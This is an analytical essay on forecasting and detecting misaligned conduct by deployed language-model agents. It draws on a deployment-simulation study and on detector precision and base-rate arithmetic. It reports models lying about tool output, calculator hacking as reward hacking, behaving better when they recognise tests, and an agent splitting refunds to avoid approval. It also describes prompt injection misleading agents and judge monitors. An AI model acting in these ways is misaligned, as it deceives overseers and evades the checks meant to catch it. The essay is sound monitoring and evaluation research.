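Even an error-free log can fit more than one rule. If every task in it has one, two or three look-ups, the true rule could be "at most three" or "as many as needed". Ammons and colleagues cite E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that correct examples alone can't always identify the rule behind them. In practice, specification miners produced many rules that nobody wanted. Le Goues (2009), in *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, put the share of false positives at 90–99% for the automatic techniques of the time.

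Labels help with both problems. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines safety rules using trajectories that people have marked as safe or unsafe, 191 from agents that run code and 100 from household robots. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) still lists mining rules from labeled agent logs as a direction for research. Labeling requires human judgment again, but judging examples is easier than thinking of rules in advance. A refunds manager who would never have thought to forbid split refunds may well object on seeing one.

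In Jackson's terms, a mined rule is indicative because it describes what agents did. It becomes a permission only when someone with the authority to adopt it does so.

### Replaying requests to an unreleased model

A log of customers' requests is more trustworthy than a log of an agent's actions. The requests show what customers ask for, however badly the old agent answered. Deployment simulation takes advantage of this by replaying recorded requests to an unreleased model to forecast how often it will misbehave in use. OpenAI published the method in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

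1. Sample recent conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and discard everything that followed.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the instructions for the graders that detect each kind, and use the share of replies they flag as the forecast.
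5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Freezing the graders makes the comparison fair. If the developer switched to a stricter grader after release, a good forecast would look too low.

These steps supply all three parts of the formula for an agent's failures. The recorded conversations represent the profile p, the new model's replies represent its behavior q, and the graders apply the definition of failure F, which people still have to write.

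The method simulates one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how a customer would respond to the new model or what the model would do next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### The GPT-5.4 forecasts

The main test was a set of forecasts for GPT-5.4, a model that OpenAI released in March 2026 and has since replaced. The forecasts covered 20 categories of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about a tool's output. The researchers also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models in the series. They analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. They excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed this use of their data, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

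The team registered its first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set on April 20. This set came after the release but was still blind, because no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. OpenAI had been testing each model for this on difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

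The comparison of the two methods covers nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4. Simulation was right in all four, and the difficult prompts were right in two.

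Simulation has a clear advantage, though these figures slightly overstate it. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties in the extremism category, where the measured failure rate was zero both before and after each release. Also, nobody could have known in advance which rates would change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

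Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
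| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. Simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but it rose, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

Overall, simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The team had registered a scoring rule that penalizes forecasts more for assigning lower probability to the observed counts. By that rule, simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. Its gain on lying about tools and its loss on fabricated facts nearly canceled out, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

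Simulation was more useful where behavior changed. Its estimates were closer to the new rates than the old rates were in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is a good forecast, and any flaw in the replay makes the simulated estimate worse. A developer doesn't know beforehand which case applies, so it is best to treat a large forecast change as a reason to investigate.

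In six of nine categories, simulation also beat rate estimates based on the difficult prompts. The statistical test gave p = 0.047, but the researchers don't count the result as confirmation because they had corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking means using the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. It is a kind of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit for something other than what its trainers wanted. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their automated search would have caught it before that model's release. Nobody had to list the behavior first, an advantage over a written envelope. But this is one fairly common behavior, so it is limited evidence that the search would find others.

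For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new misbehavior would occur in more than about 3 replies per 100,000, and its search of real conversations found none. A behavior at that rate would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The team assumed that its search never misses a behavior that occurs at least 10 times. The result is weaker evidence for the prediction if the search can miss all 20 occurrences of a behavior.

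Finding calculator hacking was easier than forecasting its rate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by only a factor of three. A developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, when in fact the rate rose.

Errors this large were unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases. If the shop forecast six split refunds a day, an error of that size would mean an actual count between four and nine, while a 21-fold error could mean 126.

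### Separating imperfect replay from changed traffic

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from real use, or because users have started asking for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to it. Any difference between the model's behavior in that replay and in real use must come from the replay, because the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing replays of old and new conversations shows the effect of changes in what users ask for.

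Suppose the shop replays last month's tasks to a new agent and forecasts 10 split refunds per 100,000 tasks. After launch, it observes 36. It then replays the new month's tasks to the same agent and gets 12.

| Comparison | Rates per 100,000 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Changed traffic: old tasks replayed, new tasks replayed | 10 and 12 | 1.2-fold |
| Imperfect replay: new tasks replayed, real use | 12 and 36 | 3-fold |
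| Whole forecast: old tasks replayed, real use | 10 and 36 | 3.6-fold |

Here the errors multiply to 1.2 × 3 = 3.6, but errors can also cancel. If the second replay had given 20 and real use had given 10, the forecast would have been exactly right despite two twofold errors.

For GPT-5.4, imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors, including the miss on calculator hacking. With perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a mismatch between the software that generated replies in the replay and the software used in production, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because developers have more control over their own software than over changes in their customers. However, the 2.5-fold figure comes from successive versions of one product, and a new tool or new users could change the traffic much more.

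### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because each step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files may have since changed or been deleted. The developer can't safely connect the unreleased agent to live systems instead, because it might cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast.

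Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had produced the original trajectories, GPT-5.5 was the model under test, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the original trajectory, so that it could return the same result for the same call;
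- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands;
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 two versions of the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

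A simulation that looks real can still give the wrong rate of misbehavior, especially when the judge is the same model as the simulator. The study checked the rates more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's traffic to GPT-5.4 with simulated tools. The simulated rates were similar to the real ones, "just about, within error bars" according to OpenAI. The study also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but does not compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's behavior in use.

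The original trajectory is less helpful when the new agent takes a different path. Suppose the shop's old agent split a 180-euro refund and the new one emails the staff for approval. The log contains no reply to that email, so the simulator has to generate one. If it always generates a quick approval, the shop won't learn what the agent does when the approver is slow to respond. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so a simulator that leaves out such failures could produce forecasts of misbehavior that are much too low.

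### Recognizing a test

A model may behave better when it identifies a situation as a test than it would in use. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare real conversations, replayed conversations and ordinary tests, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model judged whether each record came from a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and a second searched for any reasoning about oversight or grading.

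| Material | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests that tempt the model to deceive or sabotage | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests that tempt it to game the grading | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
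| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

Replayed conversations were about as hard to recognize as real ones. Ordinary tests were easy to spot, mostly from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Real conversations that looked like tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The model mentioned being tested slightly less often in replays than in real use. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and other surprises prompt the model to mention being tested, and the ordinary replays contained fewer of them. If so, the low figure is partly a sign that the replays were unrealistically free of surprises.

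### Failures too rare to appear

A replay can only find misbehavior that occurs in the sample. Suppose a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations and a developer replays 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

So nine times out of ten, the replay does not contain the failure. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, a developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs about 30 million conversations. If the failure appears once in the million, the obvious estimate of its rate is one in a million, which is ten times too high.

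OpenAI puts the practical limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A behavior that rare would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, and 37% of samples that size would contain no cases. The company therefore still uses difficult prompts and hired attackers to look for rare, severe failures.

Oversampling risky cases can make it possible to measure rarer behavior. Suppose refunds above 100 euros make up 1% of the shop's tasks. A random sample of 10,000 tasks contains about 100 of them. If the agent splits 0.4% of large refunds, the sample will probably show no splits. If the shop replays 5,000 large refunds instead, it should see about 20. Multiplying the 0.4% by the 1% share gives a rate of 4 splits per 100,000 tasks overall. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating.

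Oversampling requires some idea of where the danger is. It also can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool the old agent never had, because no recorded request involves that tool.

### Records that don't distinguish failures

Many logs record that a task failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that this missing detail can make software look more reliable than the evidence allows. They consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their method, the assessor states a few beliefs about the monitor, such as 90% confidence that it meets its design target. The method then calculates the lowest confidence in the monitor's reliability that is consistent with those beliefs and the record.

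The missing detail makes no difference until the record contains a failure, but then it matters a great deal. In one example, the monitor fails after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who doesn't know the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and can also assume that neither type is rarer than some minimum, needs about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many. Without that assumption, no number of correct decisions is enough.

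The reason for the last result is that the assessor may have trusted the monitor because a good one would practically never miss a danger. A single missed danger then shows that the monitor is not good, whatever happens afterwards. If the record shows only "one failure", that failure could have been a needless intervention, so confidence recovers too easily.

The targets in this example are far stricter than a shop's, and the method deliberately uses worst-case assumptions, so the 1,000-fold gap doesn't apply to the shop. But the shop's log should still distinguish a refund to a stranger from an email with the wrong order number. If the log gives only the total number of failures, the shop can calculate its confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest result. With two failures and two possible types, that means three calculations.

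Safeguards also keep some outcomes out of the record. When the monitor stops the car, nobody sees whether it would have crashed. Likewise, when software blocks a refund, the log doesn't show whether the refund would have been wrong, so someone has to work that out from the order.

### Starting without past traffic

A deployer with no agent logs often has other records. The shop's staff have probably answered customer emails for years. The shop can count the requests in those emails to build a profile and replay them to the agent, although customers may write differently to a machine. Public collections of chatbot conversations are a weaker substitute, and few involve a shop's tools.

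*AgenTest* (2026) uses a language model to extract business rules from the agent's own materials and checks the quotations supporting each rule against the original text. The model then suggests unstated rules for each tool, based on general knowledge of the field, the tool's purpose, and whether the tool changes data. For a refund tool, it might suggest checking whether the order has already been refunded. These suggestions could fill gaps in the written policy, but someone at the shop has to decide which to adopt.

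A language model can also play the customer, but simulated customers are easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike, gave more information at the start and objected less when something went wrong. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

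Some of these faults don't show up in the agent's score. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the simulated user volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent may complete the task without showing whether it would have asked. In the shop's tests, the same fault could hide that an agent changes delivery addresses without checking who is asking. Simulated customers are good for finding an agent's crude faults cheaply, but the shop shouldn't use the agent's success rate with them as a forecast.

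The best substitute for past traffic is a small amount of real traffic. In shadow mode, the agent receives real requests and proposes actions, but staff handle the requests themselves. The shop can compare the agent's proposed refunds with the ones staff issued without risking any money. Since customers never see the agent's replies, shadow mode doesn't show how a longer conversation with the agent would go.

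The shop can then let the agent handle 100 tasks a day, with staff reviewing each one. After 30 days without a failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At full volume, that would still allow 10 failures a day, so the shop might move to 1,000 tasks a day first. Only about 90 of the month's tasks would be account changes, which puts their limit at 3.3%, so the shop could keep staff reviewing those for longer.

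## How deviations are detected and why most alarms can be false

The shop's staff can read every trajectory when the agent handles 100 tasks a day, but not when it handles 10,000, so software has to pick out the ones worth reading. The software can check each trajectory against declared rules, score how far it is from past behavior, or have a language model judge it against a written scope.

### Three ways to compare a trajectory with the envelope

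| Method | What it takes in | What it puts out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule check | The contract and the agent's tool calls | Pass or fail, with the name of any broken rule | Nobody wrote the rule, or the rule depends on what a text means |
| Learned score | Past trajectories and the new one | A number for how unusual the new one is | Rare legitimate tasks score high, and common misbehavior scores low |
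| Model judge | The trajectory and a written scope | A verdict with a reason | The scope is vague, the judge overlooks a detail, or text in the trajectory misleads it |

An alarm from a rule check needs little interpretation. If the contract forbids unapproved refunds above 100 euros and the log contains one of 140 euros, the reviewer knows which refund to examine. The temporal-logic contracts of Xiao and colleagues work this way, and most of their misses occurred because nobody had written the relevant rule.

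A learned score needs no rules, but someone has to choose a threshold. Suppose that in past tasks, the agent's next step after a refund was an email 97% of the time, a second refund 2% of the time and another look-up 1% of the time. A common score is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the step's probability, so halving the probability adds one point. The email scores 0.04, the second refund 5.6 and the extra look-up 6.6.

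With 1,200 refund tasks a day, the shop has about 24 second refunds and 12 extra look-ups. Most of the second refunds go to customers who returned two items, but one is a split payment that should have had approval. A threshold of 5 produces 36 alarms, of which only one is correct. Raising the threshold to 6 reduces the alarms to 12 but misses the split payment. No threshold on this score can separate the split payment from the 23 legitimate second refunds, because the score measures only how rare the step is.

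A model judge can read the customer's messages and see that the 180 euros were for a single coffee machine. But if the only rule in its scope is "no refund above 100 euros without approval", it may still accept two payments of 90 euros. A customer could also mislead the judge by writing in a message that a manager has already approved everything.

The methods fail on different cases. An agent helping a customer with eleven parcels breaks the five-look-up rule and gets a high learned score, but a judge would probably see nothing wrong. A reply with an invented returns policy passes the rule check and gets an ordinary learned score. The judge can catch the error only if someone has given it the real policy.

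### The arithmetic of rare misbehavior

Two numbers describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of misaligned trajectories that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable trajectories that raise one. The staff who read the alarms care more about precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on recall, the false-alarm rate, and the base rate, the share of all trajectories that are misaligned.

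If one of the shop's 10,000 daily tasks is misaligned, a detector with 90% recall catches an average of 0.9 misaligned tasks a day. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 100 of the other 9,999 tasks. Its precision is then 0.9/100.9, or about 0.9%.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Correct alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
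| 0.01% | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

Bayes's rule gives the same result for any set of numbers. Write M for "the trajectory is misaligned" and A for "the detector raises an alarm":

P(M | A) = P(A | M) · P(M) / [P(A | M) · P(M) + P(A | not M) · P(not M)]

If a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and deviations occur in 0.01% of cases, the probability that an alarm (A) reflects a real deviation (M) is P(M | A) = 0.9 × 0.0001 / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999), or about 0.009. This is the detector's precision, while P(A | M) is its recall. People easily confuse the two and assume that if a detector has 90% recall, 90% of its alarms are correct.

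*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the fallacy with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

Raising recall from 90% to 100% would only lift the shop's precision from 0.89% to 0.99%, while halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double precision. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate has to fall to roughly the base rate times recall, which here is 0.009%.

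The number of false alarms also depends on whether the detector's error rate is per action or per task. If it checks each action separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate per action, a task with five actions has a 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm. The shop would then have about 490 wrongly flagged tasks a day, even though the detector's makers could accurately report a 1% rate.

One way to reduce false alarms is to run the detector only on the tasks where a deviation is most likely. Earlier, the shop forecast six unapproved overpayments a day. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 5.4 of them. If it checked all 10,000 tasks, its precision would be 5%. Checking only the 1,200 refund tasks would produce about 12 false alarms and raise precision to 31%, and checking only the 100 or so refunds above 100 euros would raise it to 85%. These figures assume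 that the false-alarm rate stays at 1% in each group, but refunds may well be harder to judge than questions about parcels. The detector would also miss any deviations in the tasks it skips, including refunds split into two halves that are each below 100 euros.

The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and it is hard to check by counting alarms. If ten tasks a day were misaligned instead of one, the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 109 alarms a day instead of 101. The daily count varies by about ten by chance, so the shop would have to read the alarms to notice the difference.

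At two minutes each, reading 101 alarms takes more than three hours a day. If the staff read only 20, chosen at random, they will find a misaligned task about once every five or six days, and the effective recall drops from 90% to 18%. Sorting the alarms by seriousness would help if the detector rates seriousness reasonably well.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. Three hours of reading is too long to spend recovering one 80-euro overpayment, but it could be worthwhile if the alarm concerns an agent copying the customer database. Low precision is a bigger problem if the detector blocks tasks automatically, because 100 customers a day are then stuck until somebody intervenes.

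### Adding a second stage

A shop can run a cheap detector on every trajectory and a more thorough one on the ones it flags. The second detector, probably a model judge, then reads about 101 trajectories a day instead of 10,000, so the shop can afford a strong model and a long prompt.

Suppose both stages have 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent. The second stage keeps 90% of the 0.9 correct alarms, or 0.81, and 1% of the 100 false ones, or one. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. Each alarm multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.9/0.01 = 90, so they rise from 1 to 9,999 at the start to about 1 to 111 after the first alarm and 0.81 to 1 after the second.

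The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the two stages' errors are independent. The second stage receives only the 100 trajectories that the first stage flagged, and its error rate on those may be far above 1%.

| Share of first-stage false alarms that the second stage also flags | False alarms left per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 | 45% |
| 10% | 10 | 7% |
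| 50% | 50 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 100 | 0.8% |

If half of the false alarms come from customers with many parcels, and the judge's instructions also list "an unusually large number of look-ups" as a warning sign, the judge will confirm many of those false alarms. The two stages will also make some of the same errors if they use the same model, or if the judge sees the first detector's alarm and is biased towards confirming it. Both can also be misled by a wrong fact in the log, such as a parcel that the courier marked as received before it was.

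The best way to make the two stages' errors less alike is to give the second stage different information. If the first stage looks at the order of tool calls, the second could read the customer's messages or compare the refund with the warehouse's own count. The shop should also measure the judge on the first stage's false alarms, because the calculation needs the share of them that the judge would confirm. The first stage produces about 700 false alarms a week, and the shop can find that share if the staff read them all once.

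If two detectors make independent errors, running them side by side and accepting an alarm from either raises recall to 99%, but it nearly doubles the false-alarm rate to 1.99% and lowers precision to 0.5%. A team that keeps adding checks because each one catches something new will gradually overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms.

### What computer security learned first

Security researchers faced all of these problems in detecting break-ins long before anyone faced them with agents. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues took the idea of a learned profile from the immune system, which has to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. They recorded running programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open or read a file.

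The method slides a short window along the list of calls and records which calls follow each other one, two or three places apart. In a new run, each pair that isn't in the record at that distance counts as a mismatch. In the paper's example of eight calls, replacing one call produces four mismatches out of a possible 18.

To learn the normal behavior of sendmail, a program that delivers email, the researchers sent it 112 artificial messages covering as many legitimate variations as they could think of. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs, so a short list could describe normal behavior. With windows of six calls, successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatches with that list in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons.

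Two accounts mistakenly set to forward their mail to each other in a loop produced 1.8%. The weakest attack produced 0.3%, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also have flagged the loop. Forrest and colleagues expected to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password, because the programs would then do nothing unusual. They did not set a threshold or measure false alarms on a mail server in everyday use.

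Calvin Ko and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, instead wrote the envelope of expected behavior by hand, an approach they published in 1997. UC Davis' *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* explains the reasoning. Detectors that look for known attacks require someone to discover each weakness first, and weaknesses in programs with special privileges are subtle and hard to find. A specification of what such a program should do makes it possible to detect attacks on undiscovered weaknesses.

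A written specification can also allow legitimate but rare behavior that a learned profile would flag. But someone has to write it, and Forrest and colleagues saw it as an advantage of their own method that they could skip this work and just record normal runs.

Axelsson then calculated how rare false alarms must be. A small office with a few dozen computers might log a million records a day, about 20 of them affected by two intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms are right at best. No experiments on intrusion alarms existed at the time, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations and factories, which suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

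Axelsson found anomaly-detection results for some learned detectors, and their false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high. Some other detectors came close to the target in tests, but those results may not hold on real networks. Axelsson cautioned that the assumed number of intrusions was a guess, and that showing detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as showing that they could.

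Learned detectors were still rare outside the laboratory in 2010, when Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why in *Outside the Closed World*. Machine learning is good at recognizing things that resemble its examples, they argued, but intrusion detection requires finding things that don't. Network traffic also varies so much that "normal" is hard to define, and errors can have serious consequences. An alarm indicates only that something is unusual, so the operator has to work out whether it matters. Good test data were scarce as well, so researchers could seldom show that a detector would work on someone else's network.

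Some of this is easier with agents. An agent with only a few tools leaves records that are far less varied than network traffic and easier for a person to read. Language models have also made it easier to tell whether unusual behavior is wrong, because a model used as a judge can give a reason for an alarm, though the reason is sometimes mistaken. AI companies now use such judges to monitor their own agents.

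The base rate is still an obstacle, but a deployer can choose how to respond to an alarm. Acting on every alarm is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that wait before responding. The shop could act only when a customer's tasks raise a second alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an ordinary customer with two tasks a month would have a 0.01% chance of having both flagged, if the errors are independent. They won't be independent for a customer who always orders eleven parcels at a time. Waiting also doesn't help against an agent that does its damage in a single task.

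### Detectors built for agents

Several research groups have built detectors specifically for agent trajectories and report high scores. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns which tools an agent normally calls and in what order. A language model then summarizes when each sequence is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to the orthopedics department. The system raises an alarm if a new trajectory has an unfamiliar order or doesn't meet these conditions.

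*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains one small neural network both to compare the list of steps with the task and to reconstruct the list from a compressed version. The reconstruction is poor for sequences unlike those in training. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model with 4 billion parameters on labeled examples to output a verdict and the number of the first bad step.

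A detector needs normal runs to learn from, and none of the three papers used runs from a working business. TraceAegis built one agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that files purchase requests, gave them a large set of task descriptions written for the study, and kept 1,300 normal trajectories from each. Trajectory Guard learned from 5,752 trajectories in two public collections, many of which were only lists of planned steps. TrajAD started from a public collection of expert solutions to tasks such as mathematics, programming and web browsing, and used a model to remove the 8% it classified as having unsound reasoning.

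The teams also created the anomalies. Those in TraceAegis include requests outside the agent's purpose, such as searching for sensitive files, and tool replies containing hostile instructions. For other anomalies, the researchers scrambled a tool's answers so that a patient with back pain was sent to psychiatry. Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good trajectories. In one example, an agent arranging a customer's phone contracts suddenly searches for new apps to download.

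TrajAD altered one step in each normal trajectory and had a language model write a plausible continuation. This produced 31,742 pairs of a normal trajectory and an altered one in which the agent fails at the task, wastes steps, or continues when it should have stopped.

Detectors can score well on test sets where about half the runs are anomalous, yet most of their alarms can be false when anomalies are rare. TraceAegis, using the model DeepSeek-V3 on the hospital tasks, found 289 of 300 anomalies. Its precision of 96.7% implies that it also wrongly flagged 10 of 300 normal runs, a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. If only one task in 10,000 were misaligned, the same detector would raise about 333 false alarms and one correct alarm per 10,000 tasks, and its precision would fall to about 0.3%.

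| Detector | Precision in the test | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis (hospital tasks) | 96.7% | 96.3% | 3.3% | 0.29% |
| Trajectory Guard (inserted steps) | 94% | 91% | 4.9% | 0.19% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 17% | 0.05% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and the make-up of each test set. The TrajAD figures are the roughest, because they depend on the assumption that its precision and recall refer only to the anomalous trajectories. At the shop, TrajAD would flag about 1,700 acceptable tasks a day. Some of those might still interest an engineer, because TrajAD also looks for wasted steps.

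Balanced tests can even rank detectors in the wrong order. When Liu, Ruan and colleagues asked the model GPT-OSS-120B to judge the hospital trajectories, it caught 78% of the anomalies and wrongly flagged about 6 of 300 normal runs. With TraceAegis added, it caught 97% but wrongly flagged about 23. Adding TraceAegis raised F1, a standard score that combines precision and recall, from 0.87 to 0.95. But if one task in 10,000 were misaligned, adding it would lower precision from 0.39% to 0.13%. The shop would have to read 567 more false alarms a day to catch one additional misaligned task every five days.

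The tests are also too small to show that a detector is good enough for rare misbehavior. By the 3/n rule, a detector with no false alarms on Trajectory Guard's 1,000 normal runs could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. That is thirty times the 0.01% rate at which about half the shop's alarms would be right. A test large enough to demonstrate a 0.01% rate would also need very accurate labels. If even one run in 1,000 has the wrong label, the mislabeled runs will outnumber the false alarms being counted. When people checked 500 of TrajAD's labels, they agreed with the category in 96.2% of cases.

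A deployer can measure the false-alarm rate much more easily than a researcher can. Nearly all of the shop's trajectories are acceptable, so the share that the detector flags in a normal week is close to its false-alarm rate. The shop already produces 70,000 trajectories a week, and the deployer needs to read only the flagged ones.

Models acting as judges without special training had mixed results. Gemini Flash 1.5 caught 98% of Advani's inserted steps with 93% precision, a higher recall than Trajectory Guard's. But it took 0.6 seconds per trajectory, compared with 0.03 for Trajectory Guard, which matters if the detector has to decide before the agent acts. It would be fast enough for an overnight review, since it would get through the shop's 10,000 tasks in under two hours.

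On TrajAD's test set, by contrast, untrained judges caught only 28–70% of the anomalies and correctly identified the faulty step less than 10% of the time, compared with 54% for TrajAD. Those judges were small models, and Gemini Flash 1.5 is long out of date, so neither result is much evidence of what a strong current model could do. The specialized detectors do worse on long tasks. Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps to 0.87 on those of eleven or more.

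The closest thing to a field test is an exercise at a technology company, where specialists attacked an agent that searches software for security flaws. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 trajectories in which they had disrupted the normal order of steps. In one attack, a file in a public repository made the agent write its report before running its checks. This is good evidence that the detector can notice steps out of order when an agent has a fixed five-stage workflow. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the exercise, so we don't know how many ordinary runs would have been flagged for the company's staff to read.

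### Why planted anomalies may not resemble misaligned conduct

Researchers plant anomalies because real ones are scarce. If one task in 10,000 produces a misaligned trajectory, the shop would need 300 days to collect 300 of them, and someone would have to find them among 3 million tasks. So the shop can learn its detector's false-alarm rate in a week, but it has to estimate recall from planted examples.

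Many planted anomalies stand out because they serve no purpose. Advani asked GPT-5 for steps that are logically inconsistent with the rest of the sequence. But an agent that splits a refund to avoid a slow approver looks up the order, pays the refund in two parts and emails the customer, and each of these steps helps to finish the task. A detector could therefore find every misplaced app search and still miss the split refund.

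Other planted anomalies are a different kind of failure. The wasted steps and faulty reasoning in TrajAD's data mostly reflect poor skill, which the definition of misaligned behavior excludes. The patient with back pain is sent to psychiatry because the researchers corrupted a tool and the agent followed its answer. A hospital would want to know about that error, but catching it is weak evidence that the detector would catch an agent working around a rule it understood.

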